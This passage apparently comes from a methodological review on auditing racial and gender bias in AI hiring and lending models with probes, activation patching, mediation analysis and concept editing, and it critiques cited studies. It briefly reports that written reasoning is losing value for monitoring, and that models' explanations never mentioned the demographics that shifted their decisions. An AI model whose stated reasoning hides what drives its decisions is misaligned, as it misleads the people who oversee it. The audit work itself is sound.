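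An Activation Oracle is a modified copy of the model that answers questions about activations, so an auditor could ask it for the applicant's ethnicity. But the question itself may prompt the oracle to guess, as it can when the auditor asks the screening model. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary work on an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

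Anthropic has moved these methods toward practical use, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning less useful for monitoring (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the December statement also says that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An employer should be at least as cautious about treating one of their descriptions as proof of what a model inferred about an applicant.

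Comparing many descriptions is safer than relying on one. Suppose 1,000 résumés are each given a B name and then an A name, and the descriptions mention group B for 300 of them with B names and 280 with A names. A mention would be only 1.07 times as likely under a B name, so it would be nearly worthless as evidence. If the counts were 300 and 10, the descriptions would clearly depend on the names, even if they got other details wrong.

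### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe that passes every control still shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may make little use of it, as in the earlier test of a true-or-false probe.

The probe may even be detecting something other than ethnicity. Suppose 80% of the applicants from group B and 10% of those from group A list a second language. A probe that detected only whether an applicant listed one would identify the group correctly 85% of the time if the groups were the same size. The model might represent this information because the job requires a second language, and have no separate representation of ethnicity.

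The best direction for reading an attribute is not always the best one for changing behavior. Among Chen and colleagues' probes for chatbot users, the reading probes were more accurate than the control probes for all four attributes. But when the researchers used the probes' weights to push the model's answers toward one group or another, the control probes succeeded for 93% to 100% of questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the reading probes.

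A failed probe is equally hard to interpret, because the model may encode the information in a form that doesn't match the probe's labels. Garg re-examined a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached an accuracy of only 0.74, below a floor of 0.80. A linear probe reached 0.99 when the labels were changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. A screening model might likewise sort names by how foreign they seem instead of by the auditor's groups, and a probe for those groups could miss this.

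An auditor who has found a representation of ethnicity therefore still has to change it and see whether the decision changes.

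## Measuring how much of the effect passes through the representation

Even if a probe finds that the model in the running example encodes ethnicity, that encoding may not cause the three-point gap. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of the name into the part that passes through the encoding and the part that does not.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains the idea with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect their recovery. The drug can therefore have a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a résumé audit, the name corresponds to the drug, the model's encoding of ethnicity corresponds to the aspirin, and the decision corresponds to recovery.

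Let *Y*(*n*, *m*) be the share of résumés that get an interview when the text contains name *n* and the encoding is *m*. *M*(A) is the encoding that a résumé normally produces with its A name, and *M*(B) is the one it produces with its B name. The effects are then:

- total effect = *Y*(A, *M*(A)) − *Y*(B, *M*(B))
- natural direct effect = *Y*(A, *M*(B)) − *Y*(B, *M*(B))
- natural indirect effect = *Y*(B, *M*(A)) − *Y*(B, *M*(B))

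The direct effect is how much the decision changes when the name changes but the encoding stays as it was under the B name. The indirect effect is how much the decision changes when the B name stays and only the encoding changes.

Both definitions include a combination that never occurs naturally, so nobody can observe these effects in an individual person. Researchers would have to treat a patient while holding the aspirin at the amount they would have taken without treatment. As Pearl notes, they would need to test the same people twice, with and without the drug. Likewise, nobody can show a recruiter an A name while giving them the impression a B name would have made. But a researcher can run a model on the same résumé as often as necessary and overwrite its activations partway through.

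Pearl also discusses hiring, but his mediator is the applicant's qualifications, so discrimination is the direct effect of race or sex. In a name-swap audit, the qualifications are the same in both versions, and the mediator is the model's internal representation of ethnicity. Any influence of ethnicity should therefore appear mainly in the indirect effect.

### Patching the encoding

Activation patching produces the missing combinations in three steps:

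1. Run the model on a résumé with its A name and save the activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on the same résumé with its B name, but replace the part of the activations that encodes ethnicity with the saved part.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and record the decision.

This gives *Y*(B, *M*(A)). Exchanging A and B gives *Y*(A, *M*(B)).

The auditor replaces only the component of the activations along the direction that encodes ethnicity. Replacing all the activations at the last token of the last layer would be uninformative, because the B version would always get the A version's decision.

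The direction in the two-number example is (0.6, −0.8). Suppose a résumé has activations (3, 2) with its A name and (4, 4) with its B name. Its scores along the direction are 0.2 and −0.8, a difference of 1. Adding 1 × (0.6, −0.8) to the B activations gives (4.6, 3.2), which has the A version's score of 0.2. The part of the B activations at right angles to the direction does not change.

### Splitting the three-point gap

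Suppose the auditor patches all 1,000 résumés both ways and gets these interview rates:

| | Encoding from the A name | Encoding from the B name |
|---|---|---|
| **A name in the text** | 57% | 54.7% |
| **B name in the text** | 56% | 54% |

The direct effect is 54.7 − 54, or 0.7 points. This is how many points an applicant gains from an A name when the encoding stays as it was under the B name. The gain could come from the rarity of the name, but it could also come from information about ethnicity outside the part that the auditor patched.

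The indirect effect is the gain for applicants with B names from the A encoding alone, which is 56 − 54, or 2.0 points. It can also be measured as the loss for applicants with A names when they get the B encoding, which is 57 − 54.7, or 2.3 points. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) calls the 2.0 the pure indirect effect and the 2.3 the total indirect effect.

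The direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to 3 points. With the pure indirect effect, the sum is only 2.7. The missing 0.3 is the interaction between the name and the encoding, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives this formula:

*Y*(A, *M*(A)) − *Y*(B, *M*(A)) − *Y*(A, *M*(B)) + *Y*(B, *M*(B)) = 57 − 56 − 54.7 + 54 = 0.3

The A encoding adds 0.3 points more when the text also contains an A name. One possible reason is that later layers respond more strongly when the encoding and the name agree.

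The interaction can be much larger than this. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the pure indirect effect is zero too, and the entire effect is interaction. An auditor should therefore report all four rates. In the running example, the four rates imply that between 67% and 77% of the gap passes through the encoding.

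These figures are uncertain. If the patch changed 60 decisions under B names, 40 toward an interview and 20 away from one, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.0 points would run from about 0.5 to 3.5. The interaction is three résumés out of 1,000. If its standard deviation across résumés were 0.30, the auditor would need nearly 80,000 résumés to detect it with 80% power.

If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning text is also a mediator. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared a model's reasoning about eight résumés under Black women's and white men's names, and sorted the sentences into 16 categories, such as statements that the candidate is overqualified. On average, differences in which categories appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision. This estimate comes from a regression, not from replacing sentences, so some of the sentences may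 reflect a decision the model was already likely to make. An auditor who patches such a model must also patch it while it writes its reasoning, because each new token can draw on the name again.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to language models, using gender bias as a test case. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

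This measure combines the effect of the stereotype with that of ordinary grammar. A model that assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" for a nurse would have a ratio of 1 but still a total effect of 12.1, because "he" is the natural pronoun for a man. An audit that compares two names avoids this problem because an unbiased model would show no effect.

To measure indirect effects, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave some of the model's neurons, the individual numbers in its activations, the values they would have had for "man". In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of these were in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with, or in the first layer. Replacing a word's earliest activations is almost the same as replacing the word, so this result is weak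 evidence about how the model represents gender. For the same reason, an auditor who patches the name token in the first layer would be repeating the name-swap audit.

They also studied attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. A version of the model with random weights showed no such concentration.

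### Searching for a race subspace

The difference between two group averages gives one direction, but a model may encode ethnicity in many. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for a subspace that encodes race in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models made university admission and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white.

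Their method, distributed alignment search, uses pairs of applicants. Suppose the target applicant is Scott, with a grade average of 3.46, and the source applicant is Deandre, with 1.61. The researchers first ask the model about Scott's application with Deandre's name on it. They then run Scott's original application and replace only the part of the activations inside a candidate subspace:

*h*′ = *P*⊥*h*(target) + *P**h*(source)

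Here *P* keeps the part of the activations inside the subspace, and *P*⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace until this patch produces the same decision as changing the name in the text. The source applicant has different qualifications, so a subspace that also transferred qualifications would often produce the wrong decision.

In Gemma, patching the best subspace produced the intended decision for up to 85% of test pairs in admissions and 84% in hiring, compared with about 50% by chance. In Llama, the best result was about 72%. The most successful patches were at the last token of the prompt, not at the name, so the model had carried information from the name to the position where it makes its decision.

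To find out how much of the bias depended on the subspace, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values inside it with the average across applicants. They measured bias by taking the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions that the same profile received under names from the four groups. The score is the average over all profiles and runs from 0 to 50. These are Gemma's admission rates:

| Change to the activations | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
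|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% | 13.54 |
| Average the race subspace | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% | 5.75 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Averaging reduced the bias score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, or about half overall. This is good evidence that much of Gemma's bias passes through the subspace. The remaining bias in admissions was reversed, with Black applicants now admitted most often and white applicants least often.

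Removing a random subspace produced a perfect bias score because the model then rejected everyone. A bias score therefore cannot be interpreted without the acceptance rates.

The results for Llama were weaker. Averaging reduced its bias score in admissions by about a third but reversed its preference for Asian over white applicants. In hiring, the bias score rose from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to about 20%, while the rate for white applicants rose from 50% to 84.5%.

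The subspace also transferred poorly between prompts. One trained on Gemma's admissions decisions reduced bias in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67. But when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, averaging the subspace reduced acceptance from about 41% to 4%. Transfer from lists to sentences worked fairly well, and the researchers do not know why.

When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging the activations within the subspace reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83. But replacing all of the layer's activations with their average reduced it to 5.05, so the first reduction is not evidence that the subspace specifically encodes race. An estimate of how much bias passes through a subspace therefore applies only to the prompt on which the auditor measured it.

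### Cues in a conversation

Researchers have also traced the effects of cues other than names through models. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five open models on conversations in which the user never stated a demographic attribute but mentioned things associated with one, such as Kwanzaa or playground games. Each conversation had a neutral version on the same topics, and both versions ended with a request for five movies.

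To find the layers that carried the effect, they saved the activations at the last token of the version with cues and inserted them into the neutral run, one layer at a time. They compared the probabilities of the next token using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. If *D* is the divergence between the two original runs and *D*′ is the divergence between the patched run and the run with cues, a layer's score is

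1 − *D*′/(*D* + 0.005).

If *D* is 0.20 and *D*′ is 0.05, the score is 0.76, so the patch closed about three-quarters of the gap. The researchers counted negative scores as 0, so a layer with no real effect can get a positive average from noise alone. This matters little for ranking layers, which was their purpose, but an auditor who wants to measure the size of an effect should keep the negative values.

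At the ten highest-ranked layers, the size of the difference between the two versions' activations correlated with how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users changed them in none.

The layers that Yan and colleagues found may not encode who the user is. They acknowledge that the effect could come from the topic alone, as with the probes and the miso soup. Résumé audits that use hobbies as cues have the same problem. It is less of a problem with names, because a name barely changes what a résumé is about.

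The study also found that when a conversation contained cues for two attributes, such as race and age, the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes for each attribute alone. An auditor therefore could not predict the effect on an applicant who belongs to both groups by adding the separately measured effects.

### Neurons tied to race and ethnicity

Hu, Li and Gao (2026) treated individual neurons as the mediators in *Tracing the Latent Threads*. They trained probes for race on three open models and looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output pointed in a probe's direction. They then checked which words each neuron made more likely. Some neurons promoted names of groups, such as "Asian", while others promoted countries, languages or surnames.

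A dataset can shape such a representation. In the study, some clinical notes never stated the patient's race but mentioned a language or country of origin. Russian was the most common language among the white patients in these notes, so the probe for white patients mostly picked up words such as "Russia" and "Moscow". An auditor who patched along the probe's direction would therefore test the effect of seeming Russian.

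The models then had to infer each patient's race from the same kind of note. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. For the misclassified patients, the researchers reversed the output of selected neurons and amplified it fivefold. Reversing the neurons tied to explicit group names eliminated the original wrong label in all three models, and about 80% of Llama's answers became correct. Reversing the neurons tied to countries and languages worked less well.

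This is evidence that the neurons affect the answer, but not that they carry the model's inference about the patient. The task was to name a race, and a neuron in the last layers that promotes the word "Asian" affects whether the model can write it. With "Asian" suppressed, only two options remained, and one of them was correct. A yes-or-no screening decision might not depend on these neurons.

An auditor also can't tell from activity alone which neurons most affect a model's answers. In Llama, the neurons tied to Asian countries and languages were more active than those tied to explicit names for Asian groups, but reversing the latter changed the answers more.

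### When the patch carries something else

A patched subspace may encode more than ethnicity. In the running example, both runs use the same résumé, so the patch can't transfer better qualifications. But it could transfer a more favorable assessment of them, or the decision itself. In the late layers, the part of the activations that differs between the two names might encode only how close the model is to answering "yes". Patching it would seem to explain the whole gap without showing that the model had used ethnicity.

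The auditor can check whether the subspace encodes only ethnicity by taking the A encoding from a different applicant. Suppose the interview rate for B names is 60% when the encoding comes from strong applicants with A names, and 52% when it comes from weak ones. The subspace then carries information about the applicant's quality or the decision. If it encoded only ethnicity, both rates would be about 56%.

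Names can also signal social class, so class needs a separate check. The auditor can patch the subspace between high-status and low-status names from the same ethnic group. If the subspace encodes only ethnicity, the decisions should not change. Patching between men's and women's names from one group tests for sex in the same way. The subspaces that Nguyen and Tan found might fail these tests, because training optimized them to reproduce any effect of changing the name.

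Measuring an unrelated outcome also helps show whether a direction is specific to one attribute. When Yan and colleagues removed a direction for gender from Mistral-7B, the share of recommendations with gender stereotypes fell by 17 percentage points, while the share with racial stereotypes barely changed. In Qwen3-8B, removing one direction from conversations with cues for race and age lowered both kinds of stereotyped content, by 13 and 10 points, so that direction can't be used to measure the effect of either attribute alone.

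### When other parts of the model compensate

A model can encode ethnicity in several places. If later layers can use either of two copies, patching one may change nothing, and an auditor who tested each separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Vig and colleagues found that in the smallest standard GPT-2, the indirect effects of individual neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, however, the sum and the joint effect never differed by more than about 11%.

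Later layers may also undo the patch's change, since the B name is still in the text and attention can bring its information back in. Hu and colleagues suggest that this explains why reversing the neurons tied to countries and languages had less effect, but they did not test it.

The auditor should patch likely components together as well as separately. The auditor can also check whether the change lasted by applying an ethnicity probe to the layers after the patch. If the probe classifies the patched résumé as group A at first but as group B again five layers later, the measured indirect effect is probably too small.

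### When the patched activations are unnatural

The model may never combine a B name with an A encoding on ordinary text, so if the decision changes, the reason could be that the later layers can't process the combination properly. The damage was obvious when Hu and colleagues amplified the reversed neurons 20 times instead of five, and 63% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers became "Unknown". It can also be harder to spot. In the test with bulleted lists, Gemma rejected nearly everyone, so the fall in its bias score from 9.50 to 3.11 doesn't show that the intervention succeeded.

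To check for such damage, the auditor can patch in the encoding from another B name. This disturbs the activations in a similar way but should leave the interview rate at about 54%. If the rate drops to 48%, the patch itself is harming the decisions, and the auditor can't attribute the change produced by an A encoding to ethnicity. The size of the patched activations should also be within the range that ordinary résumés produce.

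### When a subspace works only because someone searched for it

A flexible search can find a subspace that changes the decision even though the model normally doesn't use it. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 5 for A names and 0 for B names, but it doesn't affect the decision. The second is 0 for both, and the model recommends an interview only if this second activation is above 2. So the name has no effect, and nobody gets an interview.

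A search might still choose the direction (0.6, 0.8), along which the A activations (5, 0) score 3 and the B activations (0, 0) score 0. Patching the A score into the B run adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (1.8, 2.4). The second activation is now above 2, so the model recommends an interview, even though A and B originally differed only in the first activation, which the model ignores.

In this example, the patch has an effect even though changing the name has none. An auditor can check for the same warning sign by applying the patch to résumés where changing the name doesn't affect the log odds of "yes". An indirect effect much larger than the total effect is also suspicious, although it could be real if the direct effect runs in the opposite direction.

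The risk grows with the size of the subspace. Nguyen and Tan used 500-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 2,048-dimensional activations. Specifying such a subspace takes 774,000 independent numbers (500 × 1,548), and they trained the admissions subspace on 2,000 pairs. They measured its accuracy on other pairs, so memorization can't explain the 85%, but those pairs used the same prompt template.

Random directions are another control, but only if they change the representation as much as the direction being tested does. A random direction usually captures little of the difference between two names, so an ordinary patch along it would change almost nothing and make any other direction look important. Yan and colleagues matched the sizes when they removed a direction for race from Qwen3-8B. Removing the race direction lowered the share of race-stereotyped recommendations by up to 13 points, while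 removing the random direction changed it by 0.1 points.

The most demanding test uses names and prompt templates that were not used in the search. The subspace found for Gemma on the admissions task failed this test when the profiles were rewritten as bulleted lists. The subspace may depend on details of the original template, or the model may encode race differently in each format. Either way, an auditor has to find the subspace using the employer's own prompt and then test it on résumés and names that were not used in the search.

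## Removing or shifting the internal representation

Patching gives each résumé the encoding from its other version. An auditor can also give every applicant the same neutral encoding. If the gap in decisions between A and B names then closes and the model's other decisions stay the same, the gap depended on the neutralized part of the activations. An employer could also leave the edit in place as a possible remedy.

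With patching in the running example, A names had an advantage of 0.7 points when both versions had the B encoding and 1.0 point when both had the A encoding. So with a neutral encoding for everyone, the interview rates might be 55.8% for A names and 55.0% for B names, which would leave 0.8 of the original 3 points.

To check that the edit leaves other decisions unchanged, the auditor can change something that should matter. If deleting five years of experience lowers the interview rate by 20 points before the edit, the drop should be about the same afterward.

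### Steering, zeroing and affine concept editing

Researchers edit activations along a direction in three main ways. In the formulas below, *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction (with length 1), and *s* is the score of *v* along *u*. For steering, *d* is the difference between the two group averages and α sets the strength. For affine concept editing, *b* is the score the researcher chooses as neutral.

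In the two-number example, the A average scores 1.6 and the B average −3.4, so the midpoint is −0.9. One résumé scores 0.2 with its A name and −0.8 with its B name. The edits change these scores as follows:

| Edit | New activations | Score with A name | Score with B name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *v* | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Steering toward A, with α = 1 | *v* + α*d* | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Zeroing | *v* − *su* | 0 | 0 |
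| Affine concept editing, with *b* = −0.9 | *v* − (*s* − *b*)*u* | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Steering can show whether the direction affects decisions, but it moves both versions of the résumé by the same amount, so they still differ by 1. Zeroing and affine concept editing remove that difference, so the two applicants look alike to the model. For example, the affine edit changes the activations for the résumé with the A name from (3, 2) to (3, 2) − 1.1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.34, 2.88).

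Zeroing has a different problem. A score of 0 is closer to the A average than to the B average, so zeroing makes everyone look somewhat like an applicant from group A. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose introduced affine concept editing for this reason in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024). They point out that typical activations are often far from zero, so zero need not mean that a concept is absent. In one model they tested, zeroing the direction that separates refused requests from answered ones produced nonsense, while the affine edit produced coherent text.

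Their version of the edit can set the score to any chosen point on a scale where 0 is the average score without the behavior and 1 is the average with it. For two demographic groups, 0.5 is the midpoint between them.

### Building the edit from separate data

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing on four models with public weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that signal each group, and average its activations over all tokens, separately for each layer.
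2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Score both averages along this direction and take the midpoint as *b*.
4. While the model screens a résumé, move the score of every token at every layer to *b*.

They did this for race and gender at once:

*v*′ = *v* − (*s*ʳ − *b*ʳ)*u*ʳ − (*s*ᵍ − *b*ᵍ)*u*ᵍ,

where r stands for race and g for gender. If the two directions are not at right angles, correcting one score slightly changes the other, so the scores end up near their targets instead of exactly on them.

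The texts in the first step came from the invented decisions that Tamkin and colleagues had written for their audit, not from résumés. Using directions from unrelated texts was a demanding test because the race subspaces that Nguyen and Tan found had often failed on new prompts. The researchers chose the midpoint over zero because zeroing had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

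### Gaps that appear with realistic context

In a simple first test, Karvonen and Marks gave each model résumés from the information technology field, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, two of which warned against bias in either direction. Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all seven models, but GPT-4o still favored women by nearly 4 points.

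They then added a company name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta as the employer, Mistral Small 24B favored Black candidates by 11.6 points and Gemma 3 12B by 10.3. The gaps for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were between 6 and 9 points. Most of the models also favored women, usually by a smaller margin.

The wording of the instruction had effects that would be hard to predict. Two versions warned against bias in either direction, but Mistral's gap was 4 points under one and 13 points under the other. The diversity language on Meta's page could have explained the preference, but deleting it left gaps of similar size in the three commercial models. Those models also favored Black and female candidates when the employer was Palantir. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues later found preferences in the same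 direction.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the racial gaps. Karvonen and Marks conclude that it eliminated them, and their detailed results support this for Gemini, but GPT-4o still favored Black candidates by nearly 4 points. When the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap rose to about 7 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o.

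The college test removed the names and signaled race only through membership in an alumni network. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and the other two open models favored them by about 2.5. Deleting names from applications would therefore have left much of the gap.

None of this was visible in the models' reasoning. The researchers took explanations from three commercial models in settings with a significant gap, searched them for keywords, and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4, which is trained to reason at greater length, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The 63 flipped résumés came from this test, and the reasoning for them never acknowledged demographics either.

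### What the edit changed

With the edit in place, the average racial gap in the Meta test fell to 0.6 points or less in all four open models. These are the interview rates, averaged over the four instructions:

| Model | White names, before | Black names, before | White names, after | Black names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
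| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

Across all the tests, the edit brought the average gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, but some individual gaps were larger. Under one instruction, Gemma 3 12B favored women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6 before it. Each such figure comes from 222 pairs, so 5.4 points is a difference of 12 interviews, and some of it could be chance.

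The table also shows whether the edit affected other decisions. If it removed only the preference for Black names, the new interview rate should lie between the old rates for the two groups, as it does for Gemma 2 27B. Mistral's new rate is close to its old rate for white names, as if the edit had removed a bonus for Black candidates. But after the edit, Gemma 3 12B chose to interview 67% of both groups, well above its old rate of 58.6% for the favored group.

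Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma 2. In the simple test, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

The result is therefore strongest for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral. For Gemma 3 12B, the direction clearly affects the decision, but the edit disturbed too much to show that the gap closed only because the model lost information about race. Making the same edit along a random direction would help separate the effect of losing that information from the effect of the wider disturbance, but the researchers did not report this control.

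In the college test, the edit reduced the gap to about 1 point or less in three models. In Gemma 3 12B, it reversed the gap, from 7.6 points favoring the Black colleges to 2.1 points favoring the white colleges.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college signals more than race, but they consider this result their best evidence that race explains the preference for the Black colleges. The directions came from names in unrelated texts, and names contain no information about a college's academic focus. Part of the effect must therefore come from something the names and the colleges share. Race is the obvious candidate, though social class is also possible.

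### Limits of the hiring study

The prompts described the employer in detail but barely described the job. A real employer would include a detailed job description, which might reduce the influence of names by giving the model more relevant facts. The study also covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women.

Karvonen and Marks ran no fine-tuning baseline, so they did not test whether further training removes the bias as effectively as the edit does. Such a baseline would need data other than the simple texts from which the directions came. The models were already close to neutral on those texts, so training on them would have had little bias to correct.

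The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are also no longer new, and the gap sizes they measured may not apply to current models. Among OpenAI's models, Gao and colleagues found a gap of only 0.6 points in favor of Black names in 2024 and no significant gap in 2026. They used different prompts, so their results don't show that realistic context no longer produces gaps.

### Equal approvals and a sensitive direction

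Editing can also be used on a model whose outputs show no gap between demographic groups. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on mortgage applications in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*.

In 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or white Americans, the model approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, so the test found no clear gap and makes a large one unlikely.

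Karvonen and Marks tested this model and found a racial gap of more than 10 points when they named the employer. The mortgage prompt was a short list of facts about the applicant, much like their simple test. The finding of equal treatment may therefore hold only for prompts of that kind.

The activations still differed between the two sets of names. The length of the average difference rose from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the rise as the model amplifying a demographic signal and the drop as a final safeguard. However, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the rise between those layers probably reflects growth in the activations.

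They then steered the model by adding multiples of this average difference to its activations. For 32 applications with white names that the model had approved, they pushed the activations toward the Black average. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

Moving approved applications with Black names in the opposite direction, toward the white average, rarely led to denials, and neither shift turned many denials into approvals. The researchers conclude that the model has a hidden bias in one direction.

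It is hard to conclude from this whom the model would disadvantage. If the direction encoded white applicants as better risks, shifting rejected Black applicants toward the white average should have produced some approvals. The pattern also reversed in Qwen2.5 14B, where steering worked best on approved applications with Black names. In a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, steering mostly stopped the model from giving one of the two permitted answers. Strong steering may make a model deny applications for reasons unrelated to how it represents either group.

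The controls leave the same doubt. When Tripathy and Buckmann built the direction from two sets of names from the same race, steering flipped far fewer decisions. But the differences between those sets were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. A fair comparison would use pushes of the same length.

They also found that adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 flipped every approval with a multiplier of only 10, which they take as evidence that the late layers still hold information relevant to the decision. But the difference at layer 46 is much longer, so ten times that difference could be a larger change than 40 times the one at layer 24.

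### Steering a model's impression of competence

Ethnicity could also affect a decision indirectly, by changing how competent an applicant seems to the model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents competence. They averaged the activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The model's expertise score for a person is measured along the resulting direction.

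They steered three small models along this direction while the models screened 111 of the résumés from the study by Karvonen and Marks, with varied names. The hiring rates changed as follows:

| Model | Pushed toward beginner | No steering | Pushed toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

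A strong push along the expertise direction cut Llama's hiring rate by more than half, but the pushes were 5 or 10 times as large as the difference between the expert and beginner sentences. Without a push, Llama's decisions don't follow the direction. The candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores on average than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16).

Fuentes and Mueller also claim that race, gender and socioeconomic status change the expertise score even when the model's outputs show no difference. They had models answer career questions from users who stated a demographic attribute. The claim about race and gender is much weaker than it sounds, because they write in the main figure's caption that they saw no significant differences by gender or race.

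The hiring results have the same problem. The main text reports that the internal signals differ across demographic groups, but the appendix with the detailed results reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. For Gemma 2 9B, the average expertise scores of the four groups ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

The evidence is better for socioeconomic status, but that difference was also visible in the models' answers to the career questions, which changed in reading level when users said they had a high or low income. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that these models hold a hidden racial or gender bias about competence.

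Wang and colleagues found a closer match between representations and decisions when they studied post-training. Post-training shifted the models' internal representation of disability toward lower odds of being hired and those of gender and race toward higher odds, and the models' choices changed in the same directions. This match makes it more plausible that the representations contribute to the decisions, but post-training could also have changed both without one causing the other.

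### What a strong push proves

Barez and colleagues state the usual view in their survey, that if changing a direction consistently changes a behavior, this is evidence that the representation influences the behavior. This inference is sound for the edited model, but it doesn't follow that the representation has a noticeable influence on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a mortgage model approves an application with log odds of 0.5. Changing the applicant's name shifts the activations by one unit along the direction being tested, which lowers the log odds by 0.02, to 0.48, and the model still approves the application. Pushing the activations 40 units along the same direction lowers the log odds by 0.8, to −0.3, and the model denies it. The decision does depend on the direction, but an ordinary change of name would reverse it only in the closest cases.

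Real models may not respond so evenly. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared strong pushes with natural-sized ones in two tasks unrelated to demographics: putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish with a Llama model. Pushes the size of the typical natural change at the steered layer did little, and effective steering required pushes 77 and 26 times that size.

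They also replaced the activations at that layer with those from a run in which the model had the right examples to follow. This produced less than 2% of the improvement they got by replacing the activations at that layer and all the remaining ones. The strong steering therefore produced the right answer without recreating the internal state that normally leads to it. The researchers chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, so the exact multiples may not be typical. But the cases show that steering can succeed without matching how the model ordinarily produces the answer.

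The mortgage study shifted the model's activations by 5 to 40 times the average difference between names and never tested a shift of natural size. The name-swap audit in the same study was close to such a test, because changing the name shifts the activations by the natural amount. It changed only 22 of 1,500 decisions, and those changes did not clearly favor either group.

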